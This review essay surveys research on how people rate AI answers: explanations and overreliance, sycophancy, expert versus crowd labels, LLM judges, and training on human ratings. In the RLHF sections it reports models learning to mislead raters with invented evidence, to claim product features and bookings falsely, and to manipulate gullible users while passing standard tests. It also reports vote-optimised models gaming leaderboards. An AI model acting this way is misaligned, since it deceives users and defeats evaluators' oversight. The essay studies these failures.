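An AI's reasons can also make people too strict. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 228 evaluators who screened 48 proposals for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not, and the recommendations came from GPT-4.

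*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the latest version of the paper, which reports that evaluators followed recommendations more often when they came with a rationale, particularly recommendations to reject. As a result, evaluators rejected more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have let through. Recommendations improved the quality of decisions over unaided screening only when they came without a rationale.

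Each new analysis of this experiment has found that AI help makes screening harsher, but the conclusion about overall quality has changed. In their 2025 abstract, Lane and colleagues reported that both forms of AI help beat unaided screening, and warned that rationales might lead to the rejection of promising but unconventional ideas. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment, also found that screeners with AI help failed more proposals, especially on subjective criteria. "Wrong" is also a weaker claim here than in a chemistry problem, because the gold label is a panel's opinion of which ideas were promising.

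Ayoubi and colleagues found that rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. Nobody can look up whether an early-stage project will succeed, so experts had little advantage over others in this respect. The effect may be lopsided partly because a single flaw seems enough to reject a proposal, and a language model can find a plausible flaw in almost any early-stage project. A two-sided explanation carries a similar risk, since its arguments against a correct answer may persuade people to reject that answer.

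### Too little effort, or nothing to check

Researchers offer two main accounts of why explanations so often fail to help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by it, and often decide to trust the AI. If so, better incentives or easier checks could reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, instead attribute the problem to the explanations, arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Most explanations don't do this, and many tasks hardly allow it whatever the explanation contains.

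Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, showing the AI's proposed route did little to reduce overreliance, because participants could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route. Showing the route did reduce overreliance in hard mazes, which take a long time to solve, because participants could trace a route to the wrong exit and find where it crossed a wall. Larger rewards for being right also made people rely less on wrong advice.

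The result on difficulty fits Fok and Weld's account equally well, because a drawn route makes an answer unusually easy to check. It may therefore be less encouraging than it first appears for raters, who most need help on hard questions. The two accounts predict different results when a question is hard and the explanation is no easier to check than the question itself. If lack of effort is the main problem, people who have a reason to try should still do better, but trying harder will not help if the explanation offers nothing to verify.

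The science problems come close to that case. They were far beyond most participants, who had a bonus to earn, yet those who could not solve them were still at 51% with a one-sided explanation. Difficulty alone doesn't make an explanation useful. This favours Fok and Weld, though not decisively, since the bonus was small and the researchers did not vary it. The asymmetrical mole in the dermatology study also supports their view, since extra effort would only have confirmed the misleading explanation. Marusich and colleagues displayed their explanations word by word to discourage skimming, and still found no gain in accuracy.

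The behaviour of Theta's readers supports the effort account. Three in five participants never opened a source, although the sources were one click away and mostly accurate. The explanation itself contained the figures that refuted the claim about Brazil, but people often did not do the rough division needed to check it.

The two accounts are therefore compatible, because each describes a different kind of question. The kinds differ in how hard the answer is to check once the rater has an explanation, which can be quite different from how hard the answer was to find. Few people know what share of South Americans live in Brazil, but anyone can compare 213 million with 430 million. More time or better pay should help a rater with an answer like that. The false explanation about ibuprofen is as hard for a layperson to check as the original question, so spending longer rereading it would not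 help. That rater would need something they could verify without medical training, such as a passage from a reliable drug reference, and enough time and reason to read it.

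## What preference raters reward, and where expert and crowd labels differ

The people in those experiments had to decide whether to believe an AI. Raters compare answers, usually without acting on any of them, and may care about tone or length as well as truth. Polish could matter more to raters than to people taking advice, because a rater who notices an error can still prefer the better-written answer.

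### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors from raters. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and treated their own labels as expert labels.

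Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive answers and smallest for cautious ones. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

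Inattention doesn't explain this well. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one answer with an answer to a different question, and crowdworkers rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time. They also marked more factual errors in the swapped answers, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced how they judged its facts. Factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals to answer did.

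The main weakness is that the "experts" were the authors, who knew what they expected to find. They probably differed from the crowdworkers more in care than in subject knowledge, so the comparison is closer to one between careful and hurried raters than one between experts and non-experts. The instructions about tone also changed what the answers claimed, which may be why tone mattered here but not in the bird experiment. The correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raised an answer's score or better answers seemed more assertive.

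### Agreement with the user's mistakes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and generated two answers to each. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. Five crowdworkers chose between them without access to the internet or other ways of checking. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers estimated this difficulty from the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true.

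These crowdworkers' votes for the agreeing answer are closer to false acceptances, because they were judging someone else's misconception and so were not being flattered themselves. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers may choose agreeing answers less often in ordinary data.

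Anthropic built the reward model used to train Claude 2 partly from human choices. The model favored corrections far more often when they included an explanation. It scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer won less than half the time, even for the hardest misconceptions (45%).

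Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They used GPT-4 to record how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

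That regression did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset whose raters followed their own opinion. The study used a language model to label whether the user's claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

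| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters had only a weak preference for answers that agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, this preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which counts against the idea that crowdworkers generally reward flattery. Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. They vote on their own conversations, and someone in a quarrel may like to hear that they were right. This result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate replies to their own questions. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, though, so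 chance could shift a figure by about 13 points either way.

In experiments, ordinary users show a clearer preference for answers that agree with them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These participants were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

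Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified model and 9% for the most sycophantic version. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47.

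These ratings don't show that users preferred false answers. The policy questions had no right answer, and the accurate version may have seemed colder. Extra sycophancy did not raise ratings above those of the unmodified model, perhaps because that model already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. Still, ratings of this kind are a poor guide to whether an answer helps. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged claims with advice from an AI. The style of advice they liked most did not reliably make them more accurate, and the style that helped most ranked only in the middle for popularity.

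### Errors in answers about code

Programmers can check answers more easily than most raters because they can run the code they are judging. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 people with programming experience compared ChatGPT's answers with identically formatted human answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Participants had 20 minutes, could search the web and test code, and could skip unfamiliar topics. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

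The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors. This suggests that programmers can prefer detailed answers despite their errors, even when they have the means to check them. It doesn't show that errors made an answer more attractive. Five of the eight answers were wrong, so someone who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time, and the 77% comes from only about 20 choices.

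Newer studies of code are more encouraging. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected votes from users who could run both programs before choosing. Two experienced programmers then judged 470 of the same comparisons without seeing the votes. They agreed with the users 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, which on average is as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). Many of the users were probably programmers, so this is better evidence for the value of running the code than for the judgement of laypeople.

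*WebCraftBench* (2026) compared people's choices between web applications with the results of automated tests. On the 50 pairs where the test scores differed most, the two disagreed only once, when people chose a polished application that crashed during its main task. In *SWE-IF* (2025), combining whether code worked with whether it followed the user's other instructions predicted human preferences much better than either measure alone. People who judge code therefore consider correctness along with other qualities.

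*DR-Arena* (2026), which tests AI systems that research a question and write a report, found the opposite pattern. Its automated examiner and human voters ranked two systems differently. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that the examiner penalised invented details while people favoured fluency and presentation. The contrast with code is plausible because reports take longer to check than programs that visibly crash, but the researchers' interpretation comes from case studies, not a controlled comparison.

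### Expert and crowd labels on the same answers

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that keep expert and crowd labels for the same answers separate. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, each comparison labeled by two experts and two crowdworkers. It has also been used to study which comparisons to send to people at all.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how often experts and crowdworkers disagree. Each pool had only two raters, so many votes were split. Depending on the rule for resolving split votes, the pools chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Jha therefore focuses on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 comparisons), and in the other disagreements one pool called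 a tie.

Yet the experts' and the crowd's labels ranked the six models in the same order. Jha argues that this offers only limited reassurance, because the order changes only if switching pools moves one model past another. The switch changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1.9. When two models shift in opposite directions, the gap between them changes by more than either shift, so changes in the gap have a larger standard deviation, about 2.6 points. If these changes follow a bell curve, two models 4.3 points apart have a 5% chance of swapping places, and two models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance.

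The six models' win rates spanned about 20 points. The next table shows what happens if more models are spaced evenly across that range.

| Number of models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | over 99.9% |

The argument is sound, but these percentages are rough. Jha supports them by noting that resampling the real data also moved at least one model 28% of the time. However, the real models were not evenly spaced, and two were only 0.8 points apart. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about 61%, so the match at 28% looks like a coincidence. A ranking does become easier to disturb as more models crowd together, and a stable ranking doesn't make the individual labels interchangeable. Reward models learn from individual labels, though Jha did not train one to measure the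 effect.

### LLM judges and the crowd

Developers often check an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater, by measuring how often it agrees with people. The agreement rate depends partly on which people the judge is compared with. Jha had three open models each judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing every pair in both orders. The table covers only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

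| LLM judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three leads were statistically reliable. Jha's planned main analysis, which included the inconsistent verdicts, gave smaller leads of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of these could be due to chance. The order of the answers mattered more than the choice of pool. When Jha swapped the order, the judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs.

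Nobody has established why the judges lean towards the crowd. Jha first suspected random noise in the judges' verdicts, but in that case the most consistent judge should have shown the largest lean, and it showed the smallest. The judges may instead have learned crowd tastes from their training data, which Jha could not test. Language models don't always lean this way. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives examples of conversations on which their ratings were close to experts' ratings and far from crowdworkers'.

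### Chance, taste and the meaning of an expert label

The gap between expert and crowd labels could come from polished answers swaying the crowdworkers, but it could also come from inconsistent rating. The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. When raters disagree this often, two pools of the same kind of people will often differ by chance.

In an invented example, every rater in both pools has a 65% chance of choosing the more popular answer, a 16% chance of choosing the other answer and a 19% chance of choosing a tie. The results come close to Jha's even though the two pools are identical.

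| | MultiPref | Two identical pools |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 50% | 52% |
| Both pools are unanimous | 28% | 23% |
| Unanimous pools give different labels | 24% | 23% |
| Unanimous pools choose opposite winners | 9% | 9% |

The probabilities in the example were chosen to fit the data. Real pairs also vary in difficulty, and if the disagreements came mostly from hard pairs, chance would produce fewer conflicts between unanimous pools. So the example shows only that a 9.2% rate of opposite winners isn't enough to show that the pools differ, not that they are alike. The LLM judges agreed more often with one pool than the other, which is better evidence of a difference, since a judge should agree about equally often with two samples from the same pool.

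Some of this inconsistency comes from individual people changing their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better.

Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, also weakens the case that persuasion explains the gap between experts and crowdworkers. It is a set of test questions for chatbots, and both its authors and recruited experts voted on the answers. These two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous, almost the same rate as between experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref. Neither group was made up of ordinary crowdworkers, so a gap of this size can arise without a large difference in expertise.

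Raters may also disagree because their tastes differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters favoured opposite answers on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, and read a sample of these to find out why. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements, formatting to 20%, an unclear prompt to 20% and errors to only 14%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes.

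This reading may overstate the role of taste. Researchers who compare two answers can see that one is longer, but not why a rater chose it. Some raters like detail, while others take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Only the second group is being persuaded, but both groups' choices would be counted as disagreements about length. A pair may also contain an error that neither the raters nor the researchers noticed.

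Raters labeled as experts may also know little about the questions they rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, all 189 of MultiPref's raters came from the online platform Prolific, and their education determined whether they counted as experts. A relevant degree is better evidence of knowledge than a rater's own word, but it isn't a guarantee. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other workers and 80.8% for local students of the language. If some of MultiPref's experts lacked relevant knowledge, the dataset would understate what real expertise adds.

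An expert's preference also does not prove that an answer is correct, because an expert might choose a slightly wrong answer over a correct but useless one. When experts and crowdworkers disagree in MultiPref, we cannot tell from the labels alone which group was closer to the truth.

### Experts who disagree on principle

On some questions, experts disagree because they have different views of what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four chatbots (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising with a shared scoring guide, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

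Only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from measurement error and from differences between the psychiatrists, who disagreed more about replies to people at risk of suicide or self-harm than about replies concerning ADHD.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. Of the replies that one psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5 on this, another scored 96% as 2. Interviews showed that this was because the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it didn't pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. More generally, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third stressed the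 user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a standard that none of the three holds.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are in the profession. The paper is also unclear about the harm scores, first describing 5 as the best score on every scale but later treating high harm scores as a sign of greater danger. If the first description is right, the psychiatrist who rated other qualities most strictly saw the least potential harm, and that psychiatrist's views look less consistent than the paper suggests. The disagreement about the chatbot's limits doesn't depend on how the harm scores are read, and the interviews explain it convincingly.

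In some of the empathy study's conversations, crowdworkers disagreed about whether a reply dismissed someone's feelings or validated them, but no two experts ever did.

Raters may also disagree because both answers are good. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia could accept as many of three answers to a prompt as they liked, and three people judged each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. For example, both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and at that rate about 81% of prompts would have at least two majority-approved answers by chance, so the 79% is less striking than it sounds. But the study does illustrate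 that raters who have to pick one of two acceptable answers can disagree without anyone making a mistake.

### A dataset that could settle the question

Researchers could separate persuasion from chance and taste by having experts and crowdworkers compare right and wrong answers to the same questions, with each answer written in a plain and a polished version that make the same claims. They should use a short test on the subject to decide who counts as an expert, and none of the raters should know the hypothesis.

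The two most useful comparisons are a plain right answer against a polished wrong one, and a polished right answer against a plain wrong one. In the two-weight formula, the log-odds of choosing the right answer are a − b in the first comparison and a + b in the second. Half their sum is a, the weight on correctness, and half their difference is b, the weight on fluency. The invented expert, who was right 82% of the time in the first comparison and 92% in the second, would have weights of about a = 2 and b = 0.5. Researchers could estimate both weights for each pool and see whether experts care more about correctness, less about polish, or both. Asking some raters to judge the same pairs again a few days later would show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

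*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) already used part of this design. It showed people correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, and varied the confidence the chatbot displayed. The displayed confidence had a reliable but small effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. But displayed confidence is a much narrower cue than polished prose, and people judged single answers instead of choosing between two.

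The full experiment need not be very large if the pools differ substantially. If crowdworkers chose the plain right answer over the polished wrong one 50% of the time and experts did 60% of the time, about 390 independent judgements from each pool would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judgements from the same person or about the same question are not fully independent, so the researchers would need more than that, spread over many raters and questions.

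## Whether training on human ratings makes models more misleading

If raters favour polished errors, this harms users only when training passes that preference on to a model. To test this, researchers have to train a model on ratings, then ask new people to judge its answers, which can be checked against a gold label. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

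### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) from a dataset called QuALITY, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve puzzles from a collection called APPS. For each reading question, the answer treated as correct came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, an average of 34 per puzzle.

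The researchers used three training signals. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Arena, the public voting site. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third. In a pilot study, people checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. This substitute correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

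New people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience could run the code and had ten minutes per program. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round.

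| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain why those rates rose.

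The judges also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When half the answers are right, discrimination equals 100 points minus twice the percentage of wrong verdicts. About half were right in the setting that used Arena votes, so by this formula discrimination there fell from about 18 points to 4. In the first setting, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers showed no such decline.

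Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Judges used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Before training, the model answering the reading questions often undermined its own wrong answers by arguing for the other option. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it backed them with invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing.

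The wrong programs became harder to read after training, so judges relied on running tests. The programs tended to pass these tests, which made them more convincing. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58%, but the judge caught the error only in the original model's program. Human ratings can therefore reward anything that passes the checks people actually make, including qualities unrelated to fluency.

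A further comparison suggests that the training signal was responsible for the rise in false acceptances. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, as judged by the gold label, accuracy improved and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the other signals.

The experiment did not vary the judges' expertise or compare models trained on ratings from different groups of people. Someone with three minutes to judge a passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read is close to a non-expert, whatever their education. The programmers had relevant knowledge but still accepted almost half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Their results don't show how much that knowledge helped, because there was no less expert group to compare them with.

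### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup may explain much of this result. They had planned to build on the experiment and found the problems when they reran its code. Wen and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025, and Chandna and colleagues presented their critique there in 2026.

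One fault was that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the language model saw it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not contain enough information to settle the question. The other fault was that the reward models never received the passage, so they had to score an argument about a story without being able to check it against the text. With both faults, the language model had little chance of becoming more accurate, but it could still become more persuasive. In the rerun, it learned to give the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time.

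Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting that used Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model give its argument before its answer. In the original, accuracy slipped from about 52% to 50% during training while the reward rose. After the changes, both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

Their evidence does not fully support their explanation of this reversal, which attributes the original gaming entirely to the missing text. When they put both faults back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the gaming did not return, so the newer model or the changed order of argument and answer must have played a part. They also count training as gaming only if accuracy falls while reward rises. This excludes a model that gains reward at constant accuracy, which is close to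 what Wen and colleagues reported.

Some of the 23-point gain may also have come from learning the format. In the training curves, accuracy starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Chandna and colleagues mention that the model sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer, so it may have improved partly by finishing its answers. But they also found that restoring the full passage made a large difference to the same newer model's accuracy, which supports their main criticism.

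The repaired experiment covers only one of the three settings, and no people judged its answers. For programming, the critics found milder faults and did not rerun the training. The original experiment cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

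The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They added that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that many companies can't afford to train without it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other aids for checking arguments.

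The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the language model. A reward model without the story resembles a layperson who rates the ibuprofen answers but cannot check them, which in the two-weight formula is a rater whose a is close to zero. Such raters exist, so the result is relevant to them. But shortening the passage also hid the answer from the language model, whereas a chatbot often has the information it needs about ibuprofen. The reading experiment therefore shows what training can do when neither the model nor the source of its reward can see the correct answer.

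Even the repaired experiment does not show whether the remaining errors became more convincing. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired experiment, while the false acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. Users would be misled less often overall, but they would catch a much smaller share of the errors they saw.

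### When the model has the facts

A model may also learn to make false claims even when it has the correct information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants in an invented marketplace. The assistant received a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices and had to ask about the rest. The researchers compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified the assistant's claims about the feature the customer wanted.

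| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant claimed that a product had a feature in about two thirds of the cases where its own table showed the opposite. Liang and colleagues estimated the probability the model assigned to each claim being true. These estimates changed much less than the claims did, which suggests that training mostly changed what the model asserted and left its underlying information intact.

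This result can therefore occur without the shortened passages used in the reading experiment. In both experiments, the reward came from raters who could not check the answer. Customers in the shop gave their verdict before they could discover a false claim, which a rater with the product table would probably have penalised. However, the shop evidence comes from small models in a simulation, where the training goal was customer satisfaction rather than a considered judgement of quality.

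*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied training on user ratings, with language models playing the users. The trained models learned to endorse harmful plans that users already favoured. They also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it had failed, because the user could not see the error. The critique, which Carroll co-wrote, accepts that training on user ratings can make models manipulative and doubts only the evidence about hired raters.

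The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions that came with their messages, and it harmfully encouraged them while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the model before training. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model then began to talk users out of booking.

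Some of the simulated users' descriptions openly implied that they were gullible, which made the model's task easier, although Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on this. They did not test whether a model would also learn to treat novices differently from experts, but this seems possible because a question often reveals how much the person knows. Someone who asks about ibuprofen "with an ACE inhibitor" probably knows more pharmacology than someone who asks about "my blood pressure pill". If only the second person rates a reassuring wrong answer highly, a model trained on both people's ratings could learn to give such answers only to people who ask in that way.

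Hired raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note that it can then exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. A preference for polished answers among non-experts would be one such weakness.

Developers may also fail to notice the damage in the reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted a growing share of the labels used to train reward models with up to two billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, yet the standard measure of accuracy, how often the reward model picks the preferred answer in a pair, barely changed. This measure may be even less useful when answers have swayed the raters, because the test pairs usually come from the same pool of raters, and a reward model that has learned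 their shared bias will agree with them more often.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

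The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

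These testers were experienced designers of model behaviour, not experts in medicine or law. They had also spent much longer with the model than a user spends giving a thumbs-up. A little flattery in a single reply may be pleasant or harmless, and the pattern may become obvious only over many replies. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

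The testers' warning was vague. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It has since promised to add one, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when trials with users go well.

The episode doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company has not published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Its account also concerns excessive agreement and validation, not factual errors. The episode does show that a deployed model can please users in a trial while getting worse by its developer's own standards, and that a company can knowingly follow users over experts when the two disagree.

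### What arena votes reward

Public voting sites compare many more models, and companies have a commercial reason to rank highly on them. In April 2025, LMArena (now Arena) complained that Meta had not made clear that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A high rank can therefore reflect training for votes as well as better answers.

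Some models evidently owed part of their rank to how they presented their answers, since the rankings changed noticeably when Li and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting in August 2024. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place with the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT.

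The list of corrections has since grown. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's rival site also adjusts for how long answers take to load, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded two new biases in votes cast during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

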